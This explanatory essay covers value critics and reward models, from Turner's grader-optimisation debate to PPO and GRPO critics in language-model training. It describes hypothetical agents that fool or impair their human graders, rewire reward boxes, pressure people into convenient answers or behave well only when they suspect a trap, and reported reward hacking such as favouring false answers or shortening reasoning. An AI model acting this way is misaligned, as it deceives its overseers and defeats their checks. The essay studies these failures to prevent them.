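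A commenter under *What Values May an AI Learn?* objected that the hypothesis applies mainly to the world model, which has little freedom because it has to predict rich data such as whole images. The critic predicts only a single number, and many different combinations of concepts can do that. Another commenter replied that a single number can carry a lot of information over a long training run if a capable judge assigns it in varied situations.

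The CoinRun results support both points. Training on 100,000 levels left the goal ambiguous, but moving the coin in 2 per cent of them helped greatly. An engineer who can anticipate which situations distinguish the possible goals can therefore narrow the choice of value estimates considerably. Byrnes worries that concepts will change, so that some of these situations will involve ideas that neither the engineer nor the agent had during training.

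The fourth premise is easiest to accept for an agent that acts in the open world and keeps learning. A robot that repeats one task in one factory may rarely leave its training conditions. *What Values May an AI Learn?* considers the opposite extreme, an AI that has become able to take over the world. Its options would differ from anything in training, and no one could safely test it in that position, because a failed test would itself be the disaster. The paper therefore aims to predict what a critic will learn instead of relying on trial and error. The example shows that past good behaviour would be weak evidence that a critic's values would turn out well in that position, but it doesn't show that they would turn out badly.

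### The critic as a handle

Herd sees the same design as an opportunity. If one component largely governs what an agent pursues, engineers can inspect and train that component instead of trying to understand the whole system. *What Values May an AI Learn?* agrees that having a clear critic is better than having goals spread through many entangled computations.

In the cleaning robot example, an engineer could give the critic a description of dirt under a rug before deployment and read its estimate. A value of 10 would reveal the fault without a robot having to hide any dirt. Naderi and colleagues did something similar when they removed diamonds and pickaxes from their critic's input.

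Herd goes further and proposes editing the critic. Engineers would first let the agent develop a good model of the world while they could still control the agent. They would then prompt it to think about, say, helping people get what they want. While the matching concepts were active, they would strengthen every connection from those concepts to the critic. From then on, the planner would favour plans that involve those concepts, and the critic would gradually train new habits in the actor.

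Choosing the concepts may be harder than raising their values. Suppose thinking about helping activates two features in the world model, one for solving someone's problem and one for receiving thanks. The engineers raise the weight of each from 0 to 5. A plan that solves the problem and earns thanks now scores 10. A plan that solves the problem without earning thanks scores 5, and so does flattery that earns thanks without solving anything. The edit reproduces the ambiguity of the reward history, though the engineers can look for it by testing these last two plans separately.

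Further training can also undo the edit. If the reward function assigns zero reward to helping and the critic moves a tenth of the way towards the actual return after each attempt, an edited value of 10 falls to about 1.2 after 20 attempts. To keep the edited value, the engineers would have to stop training the critic or change the reward function to match. If they stopped training it, the agent could not learn the value of new ideas, the ability Byrnes considers essential.

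Herd lists several of these difficulties himself. Engineers would still need to find the right concepts in the world model and decide what they want, and the agent's values might shift once they no longer controlled it. He also calls it "terrifyingly dangerous" to let a system choose its own subgoals, because there is no clear line between those and its final goals.

Another commenter under Herd's post doubted that a critic could remain stable if it could value any idea. If imagining freedom felt rewarding, a person could daydream instead of acting, which is a form of wireheading (triggering one's own reward directly). The commenter thought a critic must be firmly grounded in basic needs. Herd agreed that real rewards must outweigh imagined ones. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about meat will be hungry in the evening, and the critic will learn from that.

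Herd's proposal draws on research that links dopamine signals in animals to temporal-difference errors. He extends this to abstract human values such as freedom, but acknowledges that the best evidence comes from animals making short, simple predictions. By contrast, *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) locates human values mainly in a linguistic model of the world and its associations, which are shaped by culture and personal history. Herd considers his view consistent with that of Byrnes, who traces all human desires, directly or indirectly, to innate drives and holds that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides to reject that view of the cortex. Even if Herd is wrong about the brain and people have no separate critic, building one into an AI might still make it easier to align, as he proposes.

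Inspection would be harder in a large agent than in the cleaning robot. In his 2026 revision, Byrnes warns against relying on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers might understand any one entry in an AGI's world model, but there would be millions, and the agent's concepts and desires would keep changing as it learned. Its developers could pause it for each inspection, but he expects a less careful competitor to run an AGI at full speed.

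## Agents built to maximise an evaluator's score

A designer could build an agent whose aim is to get high ratings from its critic. Other agents use a critic only to compare plans. A chess player who picks the move that looks strongest, for example, wants to win, and will be sorry to learn that it only looked strong. In a series of posts from late 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, Alex Turner argued that several proposals for safe AI would produce agents that aim for high ratings. One proposal is to build an AI that seeks a person's approval for whatever it does. Turner thinks researchers should give up on all of these proposals.

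### Diamonds, and plans rated as making diamonds

In Turner's main example, a designer wants an AI to make an enormous number of diamonds. An actor proposes plans, and a grader predicts how many diamonds each would produce. The actor looks for the plan $p$ with the highest score:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\ \text{Grader}(p)$$

The designer has to find a good enough grader and train an actor to aim for high scores. Turner calls this design grader-optimisation, and he objects to it even when the actor's training succeeds completely. The trained actor searches for plans that the grader rates as producing diamonds, and actually producing them is only one way to get a high score. If the best plan for making diamonds scores 900 and a plan that fools the grader scores 1,000, the actor chooses the second.

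Turner's objection applies to ordinary actor-critic training only if it happens to produce an actor that wants high ratings. As he had argued about reward, grades can shape an agent without becoming its aim. When asked why he wrote "grader" instead of "critic", he said that "critic" might make readers think he opposed using an evaluative model to train an actor, which seemed fine to him.

The argument also holds when the actor does not tamper with anything. For example, a plan's grade could be the rating Albert Einstein would give it after thinking about it for a while. The actor cannot influence Einstein, but it can still look for plans that would have fooled him.

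### Searching for the grader's mistakes

An agent with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ plans to choose from. If one plan in a trillion gets the top score without producing any diamonds, there are 100 million such plans. A capable enough actor will find one, because it is searching for the top score. Noise in a critic's estimates also leads an actor to favour overrated actions, but here the actor can study how the grader works and design a plan to exploit its weaknesses. The designer therefore needs a grader that, among all the plans the actor can find, gives its highest score to one that really makes diamonds.

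Turner suggested ways to beat some quite elaborate graders.

| Grader | Plan that might beat it |
|---|---|
| People with enhanced abilities think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds the plan will produce | A long sequence of commands that impairs their thinking, so that they stop early and report a huge number |
| A model predicts the world in 100 years, and a formula counts the diamond crystals in it | A plan that exploits an error in the model or in the formula |
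| A learned, human-like concept of "diamond" responds to the predicted future | Objects that excite the concept more than real diamonds do |

Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, replied that he would spend 4,999 of the years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers before looking at the plan, and would return an error code if he still felt unsure. Turner answered that this works only if the whole procedure, from plan to grade, is perfectly robust.

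Turner thinks checking a plan stops being easier than inventing one once the inventor knows how the checker works and tailors the plan to get past it. He was about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even for a grader somewhat smarter than the actor. Simple goals don't seem to help. A grader for moving a single strawberry faces the same attack as a grader for human values, because the actor targets the grader's judgement.

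Asking the actor for less than the highest score may not help. If 1,000 good plans and 100 million deceptive ones score above some threshold, an actor that picks among them at random will choose a good plan about once in 100,000 attempts.

Turner accepted several limits to this argument. A correspondent pointed out that a grader could give 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way and 0 to every other plan, which leaves nothing to exploit. Turner agreed and narrowed his claim to plans that the designers could not have specified themselves. He also expects little trouble when the actor has only a few possible actions, and he accepts that perfectly robust graders may exist in principle. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah added that a grader can be imperfect and still safe if the actor is not capable of exploiting its errors. This weakens the requirement on the grader, but designers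 would still have to know how capable the actor is.

Turner restated his position in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, calling robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". To show that it is unnecessary, he needs an example of an agent that works without it.

### The child who wants to work hard

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She can make him either an "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or a "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well.

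At first both versions of the child study. Then evaluation-child's model of his mother improves. She has a crush on the gym teacher, and without noticing it she gives higher ratings to plans that keep her son near him, so evaluation-child spends less time on his work and more in the gym. Much later, he discovers that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to draw the scribbles, because they don't get any work done.

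Value-child also has to judge plans, and Turner gave a detailed example. On the child's first day back at school, his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that he will daydream about it in maths class. Because he wants to work hard, he looks for the cause, traces it to the conversation, and leaves, using a homework problem as his excuse. He judges several possible futures along the way, but he never searches for the plan that he would judge most favourably.

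Turner describes a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, and he calls such an influence a shard. A person's liking for candy might consist of thousands of small rules, such as reaching for candy when it is in view. Someone who lost a few of these rules would still like candy. A grader-optimiser is much more fragile, because a single plan with a mistakenly high score can determine everything it does.

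He also argues that an agent that can think about its own thinking has a reason not to fool itself. Suppose an agent that values diamonds considers imagining a brilliant persuader who would talk it into a worthless plan. It can predict that doing so would lead to fewer diamonds, so it thinks about better ways to make diamonds instead. A grader-optimiser would imagine the persuader if the resulting plan scored higher.

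This protects an agent only from mistakes it can foresee. The reader tailcalled suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him work harder, and die. Turner agreed that this could happen, but claims that value-child doesn't go looking for such mistakes.

### Can a value miss its target too?

Shah considered Turner's warning important for any AI that searches a large set of plans for the one it predicts to be best, but he questioned the comparison with value-child. Assuming that the mother succeeds in giving her son good values already removes the danger, so the hard part is how she does it. She might instead produce an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

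An agent trained to value diamonds can also learn the wrong value. Suppose that during training the agent puts a picture of diamonds in front of a camera, and the designers reward it because they mistake the picture for real diamonds. This strengthens a value for pictures of diamonds. The designers might also reward plans that make diamonds when the agent chose those plans out of an interest in pretty, transparent stones, and it could later fill the universe with quartz. Such a value directs all of the agent's planning, so an error in it can do as much damage as an error in a grader.

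Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, and that an AI with Shah's present values would probably do about as well as one with the values he would reach after ideal reflection. Shah agreed about that case but worried about larger errors, such as an AI valuing pictures instead of diamonds. Turner had already said that a superintelligent value-child with bad values would kill us.

Another commenter defended Turner's position by comparing what each design requires. In both, training has to give the agent the aim the designers chose, but a grader-optimiser also needs a grader it cannot exploit. If training works 60 per cent of the time, designers build such a grader 20 per cent of the time, and the two are independent, then grader-optimisation succeeds 12 per cent of the time and instilling a value succeeds 60 per cent.

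Shah answered that they are not independent. To instil a value for diamonds, designers have to tell good plans from bad ones during training, or they will reward the wrong thoughts. If they can do that reliably, they already have a robust grader. In the example, instilling a value would then also require the event with a 20 per cent chance, and both designs would succeed 12 per cent of the time.

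The disagreement is about whether a grader must be more accurate when an agent maximises its score than when it is only used to instil values in training. Shah admitted that his argument was loose here, since an 80 per cent solution might be good enough to instil a value while a grader-optimiser might need more than 99 per cent. One reason to expect a difference is that grades used in training only have to be right about the plans the agent proposes at the time, while a grader that the agent maximises must also withstand the plans the agent devises once it is much smarter. Shah replied that making a value-driven agent smarter is not obviously safe either, since many people would harm themselves if they could edit their own brains. He added that a good grader would reject any plan that made the AI much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. It could also examine the reasoning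 behind a plan and the AI's whole training history, which would make it harder to fool than a grader that sees only the finished plan.

By the end, the commenter accepted that instilling values was not obviously better but still thought it more promising. Shah thought they now basically agreed. If forced to choose, he would use a grader-optimiser for tasks where people don't yet know what they want, because its grader can give higher scores to plans that help them find out.

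Turner and Shah also both expect AI systems to have direct goals, even if people train them with elaborate evaluation methods. Shah thinks this is likely for most systems of the near future, and Turner thinks that "thankfully" nobody will end up with grader-optimisers. This agreement matters more for systems trained with a critic, because if they are right, Turner's argument mainly criticises a design and gives little evidence about what training by evaluation will usually produce. They still disagree about research. Shah would keep developing ways to help people evaluate AI plans, because good evaluation helps to instil the right goals. Turner fears that researchers will waste years trying to build graders that no one can exploit.

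### When a grader is part of the agent

Steven Byrnes thought that human brains more or less choose plans by optimising for a grader's output, and he doubted that anyone could build an artificial general intelligence that did not. Turner deeply disagreed. After further discussion, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing, and in December 2022 he added a definition to the first post. He defined grader-optimisation as optimisation in which the grader's output is the main or only quantity the actor optimises, so including a grader is not enough to qualify.

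Turner might think of five things to do with his brother and choose the one that sounds most fun. That involves a grader, but it isn't grader-optimisation. It would be if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

Byrnes later explained the difference in terms of an agent's map of the world. People do what feels like a good idea, almost by definition. A hedonist also marks that feeling on the map as a destination and plans how to get as much of it as possible. An agent could instead mark diamonds as the destination and still use the feeling to choose its route. Turner found nothing in this to disagree with. By this standard, an agent that ranks plans with a learned critic need not be a grader-optimiser. Byrnes sees obvious reasons why powerful reinforcement learning might turn it into one, but he doesn't think this is inevitable.

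Byrnes had an objection that the definition does not remove. Suppose he programs an AI to value diamonds, and its concept of a diamond includes something he would never count as one. If the AI makes huge quantities of this thing, it has found a clever new way to make diamonds in its own terms, but in his terms it has exploited an edge case, just as a grader-optimiser would. The conflict between programmer and AI remains, but anyone who looks only at the AI will miss it. Byrnes also pointed out that a grader can tolerate missing pieces as well as a value can. A grader that compares plans with a billion stored patterns would work almost as well without a few of them.

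Turner's sketch of a diamond-valuing agent shows how close the two designs can be. His program starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, predicts their consequences and adopts the first one that leads to more predicted diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. This surprised Shah, who thought it looked like a standard planner with a grader attached. Turner replied that if such a program counted as a grader-optimiser, grader-optimisers were not obviously doomed. Since his sketch also scores its plans, his case against grader-optimisers rests on the actor's aim and how it searches.

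### Does it help to consider only a few plans?

Turner estimates that he considers at most three plans in most planning sessions. An agent that considers so few seems unlikely to come across one of the rare plans that would fool it. Shah replies that whether a short list is safe depends on where its plans came from.

Suppose one agent draws three plans from a source in which one plan in a million is deceptive. The chance that at least one of the three is deceptive is about three in a million. A second agent also considers three plans, but its plan generator has been trained for a long time to produce whatever scores well, and half of its proposals are now deceptive. The chance is then $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$, or 87.5 per cent. The second agent's search happened during training, so the number of plans it considers does not show how much it searched.

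According to Turner, an agent's values also guide what it thinks about next as it forms plans, and steer it away from thoughts that would deceive it. Dai objected that people already think this way and still invent or join cults and adopt crazy ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would have as many chances to go wrong. Turner conceded that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed. But he noted that in most of these cases other people had shaped the ideas to win converts, and he didn't think the examples weakened his case against agents that deliberately look for adversarial plans.

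Dai also worried that an AI that doesn't search for the highest-scoring plan might be outcompeted by one that does. Turner expected the opposite, because an agent that considers every possible plan must spend effort defending its judgement against the worst of them, while a sensible agent would rule out large groups of plans without examining them. Neither had evidence from working systems, and which agent would win may depend on how well an agent can recognise a dangerous group of plans without examining each plan in it.

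### Two agents and a forged survey

A mining company uses an AI to decide where to dig, and a geologist rates each plan by how many diamonds she expects it to produce. The AI could be built to maximise her ratings, or to find diamonds and treat her ratings as useful but fallible evidence about where they are.

A geologist gives an honest plan a rating of 8, and it would produce 8 diamonds. She gives a plan with a forged survey a 10, and it would produce none. The rating-seeker submits the plan with the forged survey. The diamond-seeker would treat a 10 as evidence of diamonds if the geologist had genuine data, but it knows that this survey is false, so it expects no diamonds from that plan and chooses the honest one. If the survey were wrong by accident and neither agent knew, both might dig in the same place and find no diamonds.

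The two agents also differ in whether they check the survey. Suppose the diamond-seeker can dig at a safe site with 6 diamonds or at one rated 10, where it thinks there is an even chance that the survey is wrong and there are no diamonds. Without more information, it expects 5 diamonds from the second site, so it chooses the safe one. A test drill that uses up one diamond would raise its expected result to $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 6 - 1 = 7$, so it runs the test first. The rating-seeker already has a plan rated 10, and a test could only lower that rating, so it will avoid testing unless the geologist gives better ratings to plans that include a test drill.

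Training may not distinguish between these agents. If the geologist is never fooled in training and no plan includes a choice about checking, the rewards don't determine which aim the agent learns, just as in CoinRun. If some forgeries fool her and her rating is the reward, training favours the agent that seeks high ratings.

The company could instead reward the number of diamonds it counts after digging. Forged surveys would then earn nothing, and the diamond-seeker would do better than an agent that wants the geologist's rating. But an agent that wants a high final count, however it is reached, would do at least as well as the diamond-seeker. Adding another check only changes which evaluation comes last. This is Byrnes's earlier point about the reward signal. It doesn't make such an agent likely, since early in training an agent may have a concept of diamonds but not of the company's accounts.

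Engineers could set a trap by letting the agent believe it can falsify the final count while they secretly keep another. A capable agent might suspect this and behave. Engineers could also try to find out what the agent's decisions depend on, for instance by changing the number of diamonds it expects while keeping the expected rating the same. The commenter who had debated Shah thought that reading an agent's reasons this way would help with both designs. Designers could then reinforce the right reasons during training, or reject a plan that the agent had chosen for its effect on the grader. Shah said he would count rejecting a plan on those grounds as evaluating it accurately, even if nobody could predict all of its consequences.

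### Observation-utility agents

Daniel Dewey had proposed in 2011 to change how an agent uses its evaluator, with a different danger in mind. Suppose a box pays an agent rewards, and the agent chooses plans to maximise the total it expects to receive:

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + r_2 + \cdots \mid p\,\right]$$

If the agent learns how the box works, it may rewire the box to pay more. An observation-utility agent instead takes the box's rule, $U$, and applies it directly to each future that it predicts:

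$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(h) \mid p\,\right]$$

Here $h$ is the history of the agent's actions and observations. In Abram Demski's explanation, the agent uses its current rule to judge a future in which the box has been rewired, and rewiring the box has no benefit by that rule.

Turner wrote that this does not solve the problem he raised, because evaluation-child already judges possible futures directly with his model of his mother and never tampers with her. The table gives made-up values for three plans, one of which uses glass that the current rule wrongly counts as diamond.

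| Plan | Reward from the box | Score under the current rule | Real diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make diamonds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rewire the box | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the glass | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The reward-maximiser rewires the box, and the observation-utility agent makes glass. Turner's diamond-valuing agent makes diamonds if its own concept of a diamond excludes the glass. Shah and Byrnes would object to that assumption.

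Dewey also allowed the agent to be uncertain about the right rule and to learn about it from what it observes:

$$\max_p\ \sum_h P(h\mid p)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

This agent resembles the one that treated the geologist's ratings as evidence. Suppose it gives equal probability to people wanting only diamonds and people wanting anything that glitters. Making the glass is then worth 250 on average. If it asks first, it can make glass if people want anything that glitters and diamonds otherwise, for an average of 255. So it has a reason to ask, as long as asking takes less than 5 off that average.

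The agent could also pressure the person into answering "anything that glitters". If $P(U\mid h)$ counts a forced answer as genuine, the agent expects 500 from this plan and applies the pressure. If $P(U\mid h)$ gives no weight to a forced answer, the agent expects only 250 and does better to ask honestly. Designers therefore still have to specify what counts as evidence, and an agent that searches widely will find plans that exploit any mistake in that specification.

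## Critics and reward models in training language models

When engineers train a language model with an actor-critic method, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action adds the next token (a word or part of a word). Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out that adding a token involves no chance, so all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens. The reward usually arrives only after the last token, and the discount factor is usually 1. The true value of a half-written answer is then the average reward the model would earn by finishing it many times.

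### Four models

OpenAI's InstructGPT made training on human feedback with PPO widely known in 2022. The full set-up uses four networks.

| Network | What it does | During PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (the actor) | Writes the answer | Learns |
| Reward model | Scores the finished answer | Stays fixed |
| Critic | Estimates at every token what reward the finished answer will get | Learns |
| Reference model | Shows how likely the original policy was to write the same answer | Stays fixed |

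The reward model learns from comparisons in which people see two answers to a prompt, $y$ and $y'$, and pick the better one. If $R(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual assumption is that people choose $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y)-R(x,y'))}}$$

so an answer that scores one point higher should win 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

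The reference model is a copy of the policy from before PPO began. It supplies a penalty for drifting away from the original behaviour, so the total reward is

$$R(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is now 1,000 times more likely than it was originally loses 0.69 points. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained to score. Some recent recipes set $\beta$ to zero, so they need no reference model.

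The reward model approximates human judgement, while the critic predicts the reward model's score, so their errors have different effects. Suppose a user asks about a medicine. The policy can write a careful answer that people would rate 0.7 after checking it, or a confident but false one that they would rate 0.2. If the reward model gives the false answer 0.9, a correct critic predicts 0.9 too, and PPO makes the false answer more likely. A better critic would make the policy updates less noisy but would not correct the reward model's error.

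Suppose instead that the reward model scores the false answer correctly at 0.2, but the critic predicts 0.9. When the answer is finished, the error of −0.7 lowers both the critic's estimate and the probability of the answer. PPO keeps correcting the critic against the reward model's scores but leaves the reward model itself unchanged.

### Optimising a reward model too far

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the damage from reward model errors in 2022. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the human judges, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the smaller model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score roughly followed

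$$d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the smaller reward model. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not improve the large model's score at any given distance. It worked much like stopping the training earlier.

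This is Goodhart's law with a reward model as the measure. For mathematics and programming, many developers now use a verifier instead of a reward model. A verifier is a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer or runs tests on the code. Verifiers make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they only work where someone can write the check. A verifier that checks only the final number also gives full reward to a solution in which two errors cancelled out.

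### Why many recipes dropped the critic

A language model's critic is usually another network as large as the policy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Unlocking the Critic* that training a network takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 64 gigabytes for a critic with 4 billion parameters. In their PPO runs, updating the critic took 151 of the 582 seconds in a typical training step. Many researchers also judged the critic's estimates too unreliable to justify the extra memory and time.

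GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, needs no critic because it compares several answers to the same prompt. If answer $i$ in the group gets reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers and only one is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

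GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. When a solution starts well and then goes wrong, GRPO makes the good steps less likely along with the mistake, and only further attempts can distinguish them. An accurate critic could show where the chance of success dropped. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, point out the practical drawback that training has to wait for the slowest answer in each group.

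Dropping the critic removes the critic's errors but not the reward model's. If the reward model gives 0.9 to the false answer about the medicine and 0.5 to each of three honest ones, the false answer scores 0.3 above the mean of 0.6. GRPO therefore makes the false answer more likely, as PPO would with a perfect critic.

### Repairing the critic

Some of the critic's poor reputation came from how engineers initialized and trained it. They often started with a copy of the reward model, which also turns a text into a number. But a reward model learns to score finished answers, and its output halfway through an answer may be a poor predictor of how the answer will end. VC-PPO, a method from 2025, first trains the critic on the outcomes of a fixed policy. It also sets $\lambda$ to 1 in the critic's targets, so distant outcomes keep their full weight.

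Another problem was changing the policy too much at once. Li, Li and colleagues reviewed 74 of their own training runs, with and without a verifier, to see whether the randomness of the policy's choices had collapsed or grown out of control. It had done so in 23 of the 29 runs that made several updates from each batch of answers, but in only 8 of the 45 that made a single update. The runs also differed in their rewards and starting points, so the gap may not be due only to the number of updates. All seven PPO runs with a verifier and a single update per batch were stable, even though they trained a critic throughout.

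#### Estimates that hardly change

A stable critic can still be uninformative. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) had the policy finish partly written answers to mathematics problems, at least 128 times each. The share of correct completions, which is a good estimate of the true value, often changed sharply within an answer, while the critic's estimate barely moved or moved the other way. The researchers call this value flattening. They also found it in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid with holes in it, and it got worse as the grid grew.

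One cause they propose lies in the critic's training target. With a single reward $R$ at the end and $\lambda = 1$, the target is $R$ at each of the answer's $T$ tokens. If $v_t$ is the critic's estimate at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is its average over the answer, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The second part penalises any variation in the critic's estimates within an answer. For example, suppose a correct answer, with $R = 1$, passes through two states with true values of 0.5 and 0.9. Accurate estimates have a loss of 0.13, while estimating 0.7 for both has a loss of 0.09. Averaged over every answer the policy might write, accurate estimates would still have the lower loss, because some answers that reach the second state fail. But the critic learns from a limited sample, and for each answer in that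 sample, constant estimates have a lower loss than varying estimates with the same average.

The other proposed cause is repeated, similar updates. Neighbouring states differ by one token, so training on them moves the critic's parameters in nearly the same direction, and thousands of these updates make its estimates more alike.

Li, Yan and colleagues therefore train the critic at only three points in each answer, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through, and add a fourth near the end of long answers. They call the method SP³O. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

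| Model and tests | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, mathematics | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| 4 billion, general reasoning | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| 8 billion, mathematics | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| 8 billion, general reasoning | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

The spacing of the points seems to matter more than their small number. With three points at random positions, the smaller model scored 36.6 per cent in mathematics, slightly less than with ordinary PPO.

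These experiments used the critic only as a baseline, so its flat estimates could not bias the policy's average update, but they could still remove the critic's main benefit over GRPO. Suppose a wrong answer passes through states with true values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. An accurate critic gives the three steps advantages of −0.5, −0.9 and −0.1, so the mistake, made at the second step, gets the largest penalty. A critic that estimates 0.5 throughout gives every step −0.5, much as GRPO would.

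#### Critics that reason before they estimate

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, adopted VC-PPO's changes but found them insufficient. They suspect that the usual critic's design limits its accuracy, because it must produce its estimate in a single pass through a network of fixed depth. Results from complexity theory suggest that some value functions need more steps of computation than any such pass can provide, even in a larger network of the same kind.

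The researchers tested the idea by training ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to evaluate one fixed policy, ten times at each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and the results varied widely between repeats. The researchers then trained critics that write out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. These were more accurate than the ordinary ones at every size, and their accuracy improved with size.

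The reasoning critic is itself trained by reinforcement learning. If it estimates $\hat v$ and the answer then earns reward $r$, the critic receives $1-(r-\hat v)^2$. Its average reward is highest when its estimate equals the average value of $r$. For a partial answer that succeeds seven times in ten, an estimate of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while an estimate of 1 earns only 0.7.

A value also depends on which policy will finish the answer, so the critic's prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate. Given this information but no special training, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5 is good at mathematics, but it had not learned how often this particular policy succeeds.

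The reasoning critic picked the best of eight possible next steps 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for an ordinary critic and 12.5 per cent for guessing. The policy improved less, averaging 51.9 per cent accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4 for VC-PPO and 50.2 for GRPO. Each training step needed about 2.1 times as much computing as in ordinary PPO.

#### Critics that see the answer

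Engineers use a critic only during training, so they can give it information that the policy doesn't get. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a model to fill in sudoku grids and gave its critic the solved grid. An ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a number was right, but this one could compare the number with the solution. On another task, predicting what programs do, they gave the critic three other answers to the same prompt, along with their rewards.

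Extra information given to the critic doesn't bias the policy's average update if the critic serves only as a baseline and the information doesn't depend on the token being evaluated. A solved grid meets the second condition, but the answer's final reward doesn't because it depends on which token the policy chose.

The critics with extra information led to higher rewards than both ordinary critics and group averages in every comparison, most clearly on sudoku. Each result comes from two or three runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. The comparison with group averages also did not equalise the amount of computation, which favours the critics.

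Venkatraman and colleagues also tested TETHER, a safeguard that requires less computation. Its baseline is a weighted average of the critic's estimate and the mean reward of the other answers in the group. It starts with all the weight on the group mean and shifts weight to the critic as the critic's predictions improve. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks, but did worse on sudoku than the group mean alone.

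### A frozen critic as the only reward

All these repairs still use a reward model or a verifier to judge which answers were good. Li, Li and colleagues removed that judge partway through training. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO, using a verifier that checked about 563,000 attempts. Then they froze the critic and continued training the policy with the critic's estimate at the end of each answer as the only reward. They call this reward-free policy optimisation, although the policy still gets a reward, which is no longer checked against the correct answer.

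The critic was quite good at its original task. Given a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem, it gave the correct one the higher estimate about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for always preferring the shorter attempt.

#### What the critic had learned about length

Long answers got low estimates partly because they were more often wrong. Only 14 per cent of the answers that reached the length limit were correct, compared with 92 per cent of the shortest tenth. But even among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones got lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and estimate.

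A critic can learn this pattern without making any mistake as a predictor. If it cannot tell whether an answer is right, but 80 per cent of short answers and 40 per cent of long ones are, its best estimates are 0.8 for short answers and 0.4 for long ones, which are correct on average. Once these estimates become the reward, the policy can gain 0.4 by writing short answers instead of long ones, whether or not its answers improve.

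With the raw estimate as the reward, the policy's answers became 73 per cent shorter within 100 steps, and Li, Li and colleagues describe the policy as having stopped reasoning. The average estimate was 0.19 above the true success rate at the start and 0.70 above it later. Accuracy on the validation problems fell by 17 percentage points by step 100 and by 32 by step 230. This run used an earlier policy and critic and a higher length limit than the others, but answers also became shorter in a run with the final policy and critic, by 35 per cent after 87 steps.

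#### Correcting for length

The researchers next measured how the estimates changed with length among answers with the same outcome, and subtracted this trend from the reward. They tried four strengths of correction, defined as the spread of the correction among answers to one problem, in percent of the gap between correct and incorrect answers' scores. The table shows accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

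| Strength of correction | Answers became | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% shorter | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| 16% | 4% shorter | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| 34% | 13% longer | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| 56% | 34% longer | 29.2 | 16.2 |

The policy started at 21.2 per cent, and ordinary PPO with the verifier peaked at 25.0. The run with the strongest correction rose above 25.0 for a while, then fell below its starting point. Picking the best of many noisy tests inflates a peak, but after an adjustment for this, the run's peak was 25.7, still higher than the 21.4 to 22.7 of the pass-or-fail runs described below.

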